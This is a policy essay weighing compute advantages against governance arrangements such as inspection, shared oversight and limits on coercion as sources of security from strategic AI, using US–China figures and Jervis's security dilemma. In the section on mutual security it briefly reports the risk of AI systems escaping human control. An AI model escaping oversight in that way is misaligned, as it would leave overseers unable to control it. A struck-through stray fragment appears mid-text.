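# Whether computing capacity or governance institutions determine security from strategic AI

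## The question and its terms

Governments and researchers increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, but they disagree about what will keep a state safe as the technology advances. Some analysts think security depends mainly on computing power, because the state or coalition with the most AI chips will build and run the strongest systems, and those systems will protect it from rivals. Others think security depends mainly on governance. They argue that a lead in chips brings little lasting safety unless rivals can check agreed facts about each other's AI, share some control over it and accept limits on using it to attack or threaten.

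Two rival states, A and B, could be in either of two situations. In the first, A has nine times B's computing power and they have no agreement about AI. In the second, they have equal computing power, and inspectors from each side visit the other's data centres. A's defence ministry would probably feel safer in the first case, because A could outdo B at almost anything that AI helps with. B's ministry would feel much less safe there. A's safety also depends on how B reacts, and a government that expects to be at its rival's mercy in five years has a reason to act now. The nine-to-one ratio is hypothetical. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025 and 14 percent were in China, a ratio of a little over five to one.

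### Computing capacity and governance institutions

Strategic AI means AI capable enough to change the balance of power between states, for example through cyber operations, weapons, intelligence work or faster research. Much of the literature is instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Strategic AI is the wider category because it also includes narrow systems, such as one that could only break into military networks.

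Computing capacity, or compute, is the stock of AI chips an actor can use, along with the power and data centres to run them. OpenAI's compute, for example, includes the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which ran an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025. Developers use compute for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs it. The compute ratio is one actor's capacity divided by a rival's.

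That ratio depends on what one counts. The five-to-one figure is based on where clusters are located, but a data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya remains largely foreign-run. Counting only one year's new chips gives a different ratio. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times China's newly produced compute in 2026 if no chips reached China by export or smuggling. It also matters who within a country can use the chips. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to develop new models lies mainly with private laboratories, so a government's capacity depends partly on its relations with a few firms.

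Governance institutions are standing rules and bodies, domestic or international, that constrain how AI is built and used.

Transparency means that rivals or the public can learn agreed facts about an actor's AI. A modest example would be the common standards for reporting AI incidents that Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend to democracies. The engineer and writer Eric Drexler uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that reveal only what is needed to check a commitment. For example, inspectors might confirm the number of chips in a building without seeing the models that run on them.

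Shared oversight means that more than one state or party has the right to inspect AI or make decisions about it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposal of this kind from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and enforce common standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, so that outsiders could tell military systems from civilian ones.

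Limits on coercive use are commitments not to use AI to attack, threaten or subjugate others, or commitments to keep humans in charge of such decisions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines one such commitment, a promise by the United States not to threaten the survival of other countries even if it came to possess AI that made this easy. Patell and Guest acknowledge that it would be hard to make anyone believe the promise. The United States would make it under today's balance of power but would have to keep it in a future where the gains from breaking it may be enormous. Theorists of war call this the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later.

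### Security for one side and for all sides

Relative security is one state's ability to defeat or deter its rivals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a compact version of the idea. With the letters changed to fit the two states above, A's security is

S(A) = m(A) − ψ · m(B)

where m is a state's AI capability and ψ, a number above zero, is the weight that A gives to its rival's capability. Suppose that ψ equals one for both states and that capability rises exactly in step with compute, which is a large assumption. At nine to one, A scores 8 and B scores −8. At parity both score zero. Every point that A gains is a point that B loses, so the two can never become more secure together.

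The same formula gives an argument for racing. If A pauses to work on safety while B continues, A's score falls. Each side therefore does best to cut safety work to the lowest workable level, whatever the other does, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* concludes that the result is less safety than would be best for everyone. But the formula has no term for the harm from a war or an AI accident, and a government that gave that harm enough weight would choose differently.

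Mutual security means that all sides face a low risk of war, of domination and of losing control over AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name nearly the same three dangers: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, or AI systems may escape human control altogether. If AI systems did escape, the compute ratio between A and B would not matter, since neither state would be in charge.

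A large lead can raise relative security while lowering mutual security. Some writers believe that sole possession of very powerful AI would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could secure the outcomes it prefers across every lever of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest describe how a rival might then fear that the leader would use this advantage to threaten its survival, which they call trampling. If the fear is strong enough, the rival may attack early, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a rival that believes in it may still attack.

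A lead may also help everyone in one respect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a close race pushes democracies to cut corners on safety and that a clear lead relieves this pressure. If they are right, A's lead reduces the danger of losing control of AI, provided that A uses the lead to be more cautious. But it still increases the danger that B will be dominated, and it may increase the danger of war for both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a formal model of AI races with a similar tension, in which the gains of power projection are balanced against catastrophic risk. Whether a lead makes the world safer overall depends on how large these effects are, which the definitions alone cannot settle.

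### Who holds which view, and what "determine" means

David Feith (2026) testified to the US Senate that compute is likely to be the decisive factor in the competition between the US and China. The AI developer Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier (the most advanced) models and wants democracies to lead in AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a coalition of democracies to pool its resources and stay ahead.

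On the governance side, Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that great powers should aim for defensive systems and mutual verification (checking that each side keeps its agreements) rather than superiority. Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to prioritize AI safety, both alone and with others, over winning a race. IFP treats computing capacity and governance as complements. It would protect the American lead and also use the government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification.

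None of the writers who stress compute say that chips alone make a country safe. Feith's remark is about who wins a competition in AI, and it would take a further argument to show that the winner is secure. Much of the disagreement between the camps arises because "determine" can mean four different things.

A factor can be necessary for security, meaning that there is no security without it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make this type of claim about transformative AI when they call compute essential to it. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because a state with a ninth of its rival's chips might still have enough for its own defence.

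A factor is sufficient for security if security follows from it whatever else is true. "The best-equipped state will be secure" is a claim of sufficiency, so a single well-documented exception would refute it.

A factor can determine security by having the larger marginal effect, so that a little more of it adds more security than a little more of the alternative. This is the meaning that matters most to a government with a limited budget. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic before a Senate committee, came close to it when he called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. But he too was talking about the gap in AI, and did not say how that gap affects security. Chips and inspections also have no common unit, so comparing them requires choosing one, such as money or diplomatic effort, and the answer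 may depend on the choice.

Each factor can also shape the other. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the countries that host compute to have a say over which safety tests developers must run and which uses are permissible, so compute would shape institutions. But Feith and Anthropic both credit the American lead partly to export controls, which are government rules. Export controls are not a form of transparency or shared oversight, but they do show that the compute ratio is partly a product of policy.

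The strong form of the compute camp's position requires that compute be sufficient for relative security. Its practical advice requires only that compute have a larger marginal effect than institutions. The governance camp's position requires that institutions be necessary for mutual security, so that without them no ratio of compute makes all sides safe. It doesn't require that institutions be sufficient, and Drexler's own scheme would take a great deal of AI and industry to build. The two camps' central claims can therefore both be true, since A could be secure against B because of its compute while both remain in danger because they have no institutions. People who hold the complement view think that neither factor is sufficient and that each makes the other more useful.

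### The security dilemma

In political science, a security dilemma exists when many of the means a state uses to become more secure make other states less secure, as Jervis (1978) defined it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. His example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever Britain intended. Jervis also gives a warning that closely fits the nine-to-one case. A state that becomes invulnerable by being stronger than most others also gains a base from which it can exploit them, so they grow anxious and arm.

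Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying an enemy's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis divides this variable into two questions. Whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on attack mostly affects arms races, while whether striking first is an advantage affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

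The other variable is whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. Fortresses are recognizably defensive because they cannot cross a border. Land-based nuclear missiles could be used either to retaliate against cities or to destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so a buildup revealed little about intentions. Jervis thought submarine-launched missiles were easier to identify as defensive. In the 1970s they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were not the main weapon for hunting other submarines, so each side could add to its own without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

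The two variables give four situations. If offence has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, the situation is doubly dangerous, and peaceful states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came near this because leaders believed that attack would pay, though trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, the security dilemma persists in a milder form, and Jervis thought this case matched most of history. If offence has the advantage but the weapons can be told apart, peaceful states can recognise one another and get warning of an attack, though aggression may still succeed. If defence has the advantage and the weapons can be told apart, the situation is doubly stable.

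On present evidence, AI looks closer to the dangerous end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for finding software flaws help attackers as well as defenders, and it cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, observe that military and civilian AI often work identically, so monitoring would intrude on military and economic secrets. Drexler disagrees about where this leads, forecasting in *Coercive Cooperation* that advanced AI could design and verify defences, and so move states towards the doubly stable case.

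If defence has a strong advantage over offence, B can hold A off with much smaller forces, and A's nine-to-one lead matters less to both. If nobody can tell offensive AI from defensive AI, inspectors may count every chip in B's data centres and still learn little about what B plans to do with them.

The security dilemma explains hostility only between states that would both accept the status quo. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. If one state wants to dominate the other, reassuring it solves nothing, and the threatened state has better reason to want a lead.

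### Four combinations

The ratio of state A's compute to the other state's may be high or close to one, and the institutions between the two states may be strong or weak.

| | Weak institutions | Strong institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **High ratio (A far ahead)** | A has high relative security. B fears domination and may race or strike. | A keeps its lead. B can check how A uses it and has some protection from coercion. |
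| **Ratio near one** | Neither side dominates. Each may misjudge the other, and both feel pressure to race. | Neither side dominates. Both depend on inspections that work. |

Most people in either camp would rather see A far ahead under strong institutions than level with B under weak ones. Parity alone offers little reassurance, because AI is hard to count. Rendall and colleagues warn that two sides could go to war, each believing its chances are good. An unequal balance can also be part of an agreement. In 1922, as Jervis recounts, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The ratio still caused disputes. In 1930 a Japanese spokesman objected to Japan having 60 percent of America's strength in heavy cruisers instead of the 70 percent it wanted, because he said the difference would let America attack.

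Comparing those two combinations cannot show which factor determines security, since both change at once. The hard cases are those where one factor is high and the other low, so that either A is far ahead with no agreement or A and B are level under inspection. These are the two versions of the rivalry described at the start. A should prefer the lead for relative security, but parity under inspection looks better for mutual security, as long as the inspections catch cheating. If they fail, A has given up its advantage for nothing. If A keeps the lead instead, its safety depends on whether B would fight to stop that lead from growing.

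## Does more computing power give a state more capable AI?

State A's nine-to-one lead is worth keeping only if more chips make A's AI more capable and B cannot get around its own shortage. Those are the first two of four claims in the compute camp's argument: more compute yields more capable AI, a state can deny compute to its rivals, more capable AI yields military and economic power, and that power gives the state relative security. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, came close to asserting all four at a congressional hearing that AEI reported on. He said that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the 21st century, and that compute is the most important input to winning.

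The links can fail separately. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, stated the first two in testable form. It argued that the country with the strongest compute base would train the best systems, run them at scale and do the experiments that lead to better methods, and that this advantage would compound. If technical trends held and export controls restricted China's supply of chips, the capability gap between the United States and China should widen.

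### Why compute raises capability

The oldest evidence concerns training. Researchers at Baidu and OpenAI found that language models improve predictably as developers increase model size, data and training compute together, a history that Gupta and Reddie (2026) recount in *The LLM Mirage*. The usual measure of improvement is loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the relation as

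L = A · C^(−α)

where L is the part of the loss that training can remove, C is training compute adjusted for better chips and methods, A is a constant and α is a number between zero and one. They estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, which implies an α of about 0.15. If one state put nine times its rival's compute into a training run and both used the same methods, its model would make about 29 percent fewer errors. That is a real advantage, but a much smaller one than "nine to one" suggests.

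A laboratory uses only part of its compute to train the final model. Some of the rest goes to experiments that test ideas before a large training run. As AI systems do more of this research themselves, a laboratory with more chips can run more AI agents to do it. More compute also helps during inference, because a model that can reason for longer about a problem gets more answers right, and a country with more chips can run more copies of the model at once.

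The link between computing power and capability is weaker for narrow systems. Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a thousand times fewer than the smallest large language models have. These run on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a high-end data-centre chip. They also describe a Chinese-origin dataset for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Training such a model doesn't require a frontier data centre, so a lead in chips gives a state little protection against a rival building the same thing. Gupta and Reddie go further and call it a mistake to treat training compute as a measure of danger at all. Their examples support the narrower claim that some dangerous systems need very little compute, but don't show that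 this is true of the most capable general systems.

### Why chips are easier to withhold than ideas

In 2020 the political scientist Ben Buchanan wrote that AI depends on a triad of data, algorithms and compute. He argued that compute gave the United States its most durable advantage, because only a few firms make the advanced chips and governments can control their export. He thought people overrated data as a chokepoint. Algorithms are even harder to restrict, because researchers publish them, change jobs and talk to one another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists San Francisco house parties as one way ideas leave American laboratories.

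Chips, by contrast, depend on very few suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019. The chips also need very fast memory, which the United States has barred from sale to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. According to testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

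China can make it expensive for the United States to deny it chips, because it has chokepoints of its own. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, but China as dominant in critical raw materials. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal that chipmakers need. In December 2024 it answered American chip curbs by banning exports of gallium and two other minerals to the United States. It has since suspended that ban as part of a trade truce (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026).

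### Who holds the compute

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, base their five-to-one ratio on where clusters are located. They also report that Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, while the whole European Union has less than 5 percent. Other estimates of the American lead over China differ by a factor of three or more. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, uses nine to one, and 80,000 Hours uses 16 to one. Earlier figures come from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025), and the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

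| Source | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| Tao | Share of world AI compute (70% and 15%) | about 5 to 1 |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Location of advanced clusters, 2025 | about 5 to 1 |
| RAND | Total capacity (77% and 12%) | about 6 to 1 |
| Parrack | AI compute, October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Total processing power, late 2025 | 10 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI computing power, late 2026 | 16 to 1 |
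| 80,000 Hours | Computing power made per year | 50 to 1 |
| Hudson Institute | 2026 chip output, US against Huawei | 43–111 to 1 |

The last two rows count new chips, while the others count chips in use. China uses many more chips than it produces because it also imports, smuggles and rents them.

Parrack and 80,000 Hours wrote within a few weeks of each other, so growth explains little of the difference between nine and 16. How they counted rented chips probably explains more. IFP forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If the ratio is nine to one when China's total includes everything its companies can use, it rises to 14 to one when a third of that total is counted as American because the chips sit in data centres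 subject to American rules. This illustration may not show how the two estimates diverged, but the way rented chips are counted clearly changes the ratio enough to matter.

Rented chips should count toward China's computing power when judging what Chinese laboratories can build today. The higher ratio, which doesn't count those chips as China's, is better for judging what the laboratories could build if Washington cut off their access to them. Neither ratio can be exact, because nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that if providers track the figure, they do not share it publicly.

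The American share could also change. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre and found that a year's delay would cost an American owner more than $500 million over the centre's life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A large project takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States and 42 months in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth among the ten countries compared as places to build, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. China was not among the ten, so the results don't bear directly on its rivalry with the United States. But they suggest that a country's stock of compute depends heavily on permits and grid connections.

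### What a nine-to-one lead buys

Parrack asks whether the United States could slow its frontier research for safety without falling behind China. Parrack bases the answer on two calculations, one about the speed of research and the other about how much AI each country can run.

The calculation about research starts from a leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research speeds up by less than that because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Parrack suggests that the American laboratory might work about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If speed is proportional to compute raised to a power β, then 3.5^β = 1.9 and β is about 0.5, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. This estimate is rough, and the true exponent could be higher or lower.

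| Exponent β | Speed from 3.5× compute | Speed from 9× | Speed from 16× | Speed kept if a laboratory halves its research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 1.9× | 2.3× | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.9× | 3.0× | 4.0× | 71% |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 4.7× | 7.0× | 62% |

If the exponent is low, buying more chips is unlikely to put anyone far ahead, since even 16 times the compute would only slightly more than double the speed. A low exponent also supports Parrack's proposal, because a laboratory that moved half its research compute to safety work would keep about four-fifths of its speed. ChinaTalk makes a related argument for pacing. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so American laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect.

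The laboratory ratio of 3.5 is well below the national ratio of nine, and China might narrow it by pooling its chips in one project. Parrack lists this among the objections. In the Carnegie figures, Google has a quarter of world compute, about 1.8 times the 14 percent located in China. With an exponent of 0.5, Google would do research about 1.3 times as fast as a fully pooled China if it used all its chips for research, but that would mean shutting down its other AI services. In practice, a pooled Chinese effort could probably match Google.

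The calculation about running AI is simpler. Give China one unit of compute and the United States nine. If China spends half a unit on research and one American laboratory matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5. That is 17 to one, and Parrack describes it as the American advantage in deployment. In general the ratio is

(R − n · s) / (1 − s)

where R is the compute ratio, s is the share that China spends on research and n is the number of American laboratories that match it. The exponent has no effect here, but the other assumptions do. If four American laboratories each match China's research separately, the ratio falls to 14. If China spends only a fifth of its compute on research, one laboratory's match leaves 11 to one. Starting from the five-to-one ratio based on location gives nine, and starting from 16 gives 31.

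Under all these assumptions, the United States could run far more AI than China, so this is the stronger half of Parrack's case. However, 17 times the compute means 17 times as many AI workers only if both countries' models are equally efficient to run, and the extra workers may have less and less useful work to do. Having more AI workers also would not necessarily win a military contest.

### The gap between models is small

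Chinese models are months behind the frontier, though the ratios of computing power might suggest a gap of years. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk at six or seven. CNAS's prediction that the gap would widen was wrong for at least the first year.

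"Months behind" usually means how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this with the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. That gap depends on future chips and talent and could be longer or shorter. Any single measurement can also mislead because it depends on when models are released. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September, after American companies released new models.

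Benchmark scores can make the gap between models look smaller than it is. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a difference of just 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, despite 23 times as much private AI investment in the United States. But on a test scored from 0 to 100, scores near the top can differ only slightly. A model that scores 97 makes half as many errors as one that scores 94, and Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving errors takes about 90 times the training compute.

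Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. They imagine two developers whose training compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. On any measure with an upper limit, which they call "meek", the difference between the developers' models eventually shrinks to zero, even though the difference in compute keeps growing. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap can last forever. Given some mild conditions on how smoothly performance grows, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. They give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so she will notice less and less difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible, and will keep seeing gains from larger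 models. A narrow gap on a capped test is therefore weak evidence that compute has stopped mattering, though it may still be the right evidence for tasks where an attacker needs only adequate performance.

Measuring the gap in months avoids the ceiling and allows a comparison with the gap that chips alone would predict. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that on computing power alone China should be about 13 months behind. IFP estimated that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, closes roughly half of the gap, and 80,000 Hours likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These estimates are consistent if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as Fogelson and colleagues think likely, because quadrupling compute would then close half of a 16-fold gap.

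But on the same scale, the predicted gap depends heavily on the starting ratio. If a compute ratio of 16 to one predicts a gap of 13 months, nine to one predicts about ten months, and five to one predicts about seven and a half. At five to one, compute alone would nearly account for the observed gap, leaving little for distillation to explain.

### How China keeps up

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains its own model to imitate them. This helps developers that are behind because American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that distillation lets others copy the results of that training. It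 cites a study in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

That study involved one company copying its own model. The evidence that Chinese companies copy American models at scale comes largely from American sources. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies made a similar accusation. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The number of messages also does not measure how much a model learned from them. Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories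 have published genuine innovations, which American researchers recognise. The estimate that the gap would roughly double without American models to follow seems plausible, but it is an inference about a situation nobody has observed.

China also has more chips than its factories could make. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Some are bought legally, including more than a million gaming and design graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The largest channel is renting. In 2025, four Chinese engineers carried suitcases full of hard drives on a flight from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers, because sending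 the training data over the internet could have taken months.

Better methods also help. An earlier CNAS report estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a ninth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level in about 19 months, and one with a sixteenth would take two years. This assumes a flat budget, and part of the saving comes from better chips, which the controls are meant to deny. Even so, the estimate suggests that efficiency alone would leave China further behind than it is. The leader can also use most of the same methods on more chips.

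A country with little compute can also concentrate it on training frontier models. RAND notes that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute for this, so China can compete by putting enough chips into a few training runs, while having far less for everything else. Individual Chinese companies are still at a disadvantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

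All of these explanations are probably partly true. Distillation and rented chips seem to best explain why China's position is better than its own production would predict, and diminishing returns explain why a large difference in compute was unlikely to produce a gap of many years.

### Does dependence on American chips and models save the compute view?

The small gap between Chinese and American models does not show that compute is unimportant, because much of Chinese companies' progress relies on American chips and on the outputs of models that American companies used enormous amounts of compute to train. Some Chinese developers seem to agree. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese press account that AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites, he said that copying Claude would at best keep closing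 the gap and would make it hard to overtake.

I̶f̶ ̶s̶o̶,̶

 the reply rescues the first link at the expense of the second. If B can learn from A's models without owning A's chips, then A can withhold the chips and still fail to withhold the capability. A's defence ministry has to plan for what B's AI can do, wherever B got it. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model as good as Claude Mythos, which it calls the first model to raise serious national security concerns, within months of the American one. Theft could be quicker still. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and notes that laboratories are not on track to protect them from a state.

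The reply could also make the compute view impossible to test, if its supporters treat a wide gap as evidence that compute matters and a narrow one as evidence only that China depends on American technology. They should accept that if a Chinese laboratory stayed close to the frontier for a year or two without American chips or model outputs, that would be strong evidence against their view.

### Export controls as a natural experiment

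Export controls come close to providing that test because they reduce one country's access to chips and leave the other's alone. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China, using thresholds for processing power and the speed of connections between chips. It tightened the rules a year later. BIS, the bureau that runs the controls, said they limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage.

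Washington applied the pressure unevenly. In January 2025 it issued a worldwide licensing framework, the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later said it would withdraw the rule. In December 2025 it authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, although Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

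American export controls appear to have limited China's supply of chips. American chip output is about 50 times China's, and 80,000 Hours credits this largely to the controls. Enforcement in other countries also helped. After Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, under threat of American restrictions, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. But the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over the same period. Critics such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took this as proof that the controls had failed, but the controls may only have been incomplete, since Chinese companies could legally rent abroad the chips that Nvidia could not sell them in China.

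In November 2026 Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to American AI chips abroad. Until then the rules required licences for shipments of advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, also requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, though American companies are exempt if they report the shipments. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

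The first reports fit the compute view. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites accounts that Zhipu delayed its next models because it had lost access to chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. It estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months. On one index of model capability, the best American model scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese model scored 47.

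It is too early to credit the rule with much of this. A model released in November had probably finished most of its training before the rule existed. The index had also changed its methods in the preceding weeks, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores, and American companies had begun to block distillation at about the same time. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it doubts the effect will last. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from the chip shortage and how much from the limits on distillation.

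Even with cleaner timing, this would not be a good experiment, because the two groups affect each other. Chinese laboratories learn from American ones, so faster progress at the American frontier can speed up China as well. The size of the intervention is also uncertain, because nobody has published how much compute China rented before or after it. Finally, the controls give Chinese companies a reason to use chips more efficiently and to switch to domestic suppliers, as DeepSeek is trying to do with Huawei's chips, so a shortage that slows China in 2027 could leave it less dependent on foreign chips in 2032.

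The experiment may also measure the wrong outcome. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that total computing capacity would still give the United States an advantage. By the AI Security Institute's measure, the prediction overestimated Chinese models, but the argument about capacity doesn't depend on it. If controls mainly limit how many AI systems China can run, comparing each side's best model will miss most of their effect. Finding it would require looking at how much work each country's AI does in its economy and armed forces.

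## Does material superiority win military contests?

No two states have yet fought a war in which one side's AI was far more capable than the other's, so the compute camp's third claim, that better AI will win wars, has to rest on evidence from older technology. Past battles can show whether better-equipped states tend to beat their rivals, which is a matter of relative security, but not whether both sides would have been safer with less equipment.

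The best-known attempt to test the claim is the political scientist Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004), which examines what causes victory and defeat in battle. Biddle sorted the existing answers into three families, which The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises. Some analysts count troops, population, output or spending. Others assess technology, either by asking whether an era's weapons favour attackers or defenders (Jervis's question) or by comparing two states' tanks, aircraft and missiles. A third group studies what Biddle calls force employment, the doctrine, tactics and skill with which an army uses what it has.

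Biddle thinks the third family has been badly neglected. By 1914 firepower was lethal enough to kill troops who moved in the open in large numbers, and later weapons mainly increased the range at which it could do so. Armies learned to survive by using cover, spreading out, moving in small independent units, firing to keep the enemy's heads down and holding reserves in depth. He calls this the modern system. An army that masters it loses relatively little to better enemy weapons, while one that can't suffers more with each generation of technology. Many armies can't master it because it is complicated and requires political and social changes that some rulers find painful.

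He tested this with case studies, statistics and computer simulation. Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, points out that his three cases seem at first to favour his opponents. In Operation Michael in 1918, the Germans broke through British trenches with few tanks, although the weapons of the time supposedly made breakthroughs impossible. In Operation Goodwood in 1944, the British attacked in Normandy with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, but a deep, well-hidden defence stopped them. The third case is the 1991 Gulf War, which most people would consider the best example of technology winning a war.

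### The battle of 73 Easting

In 1991 an American-led coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 people in the attack. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, calculated that this loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. Every published forecast of coalition losses had been far too high, most by a factor of more than ten. The usual explanation was the coalition's technology, especially its air power and the M1A1 tank, whose thermal sights let crews find targets through dust and darkness.

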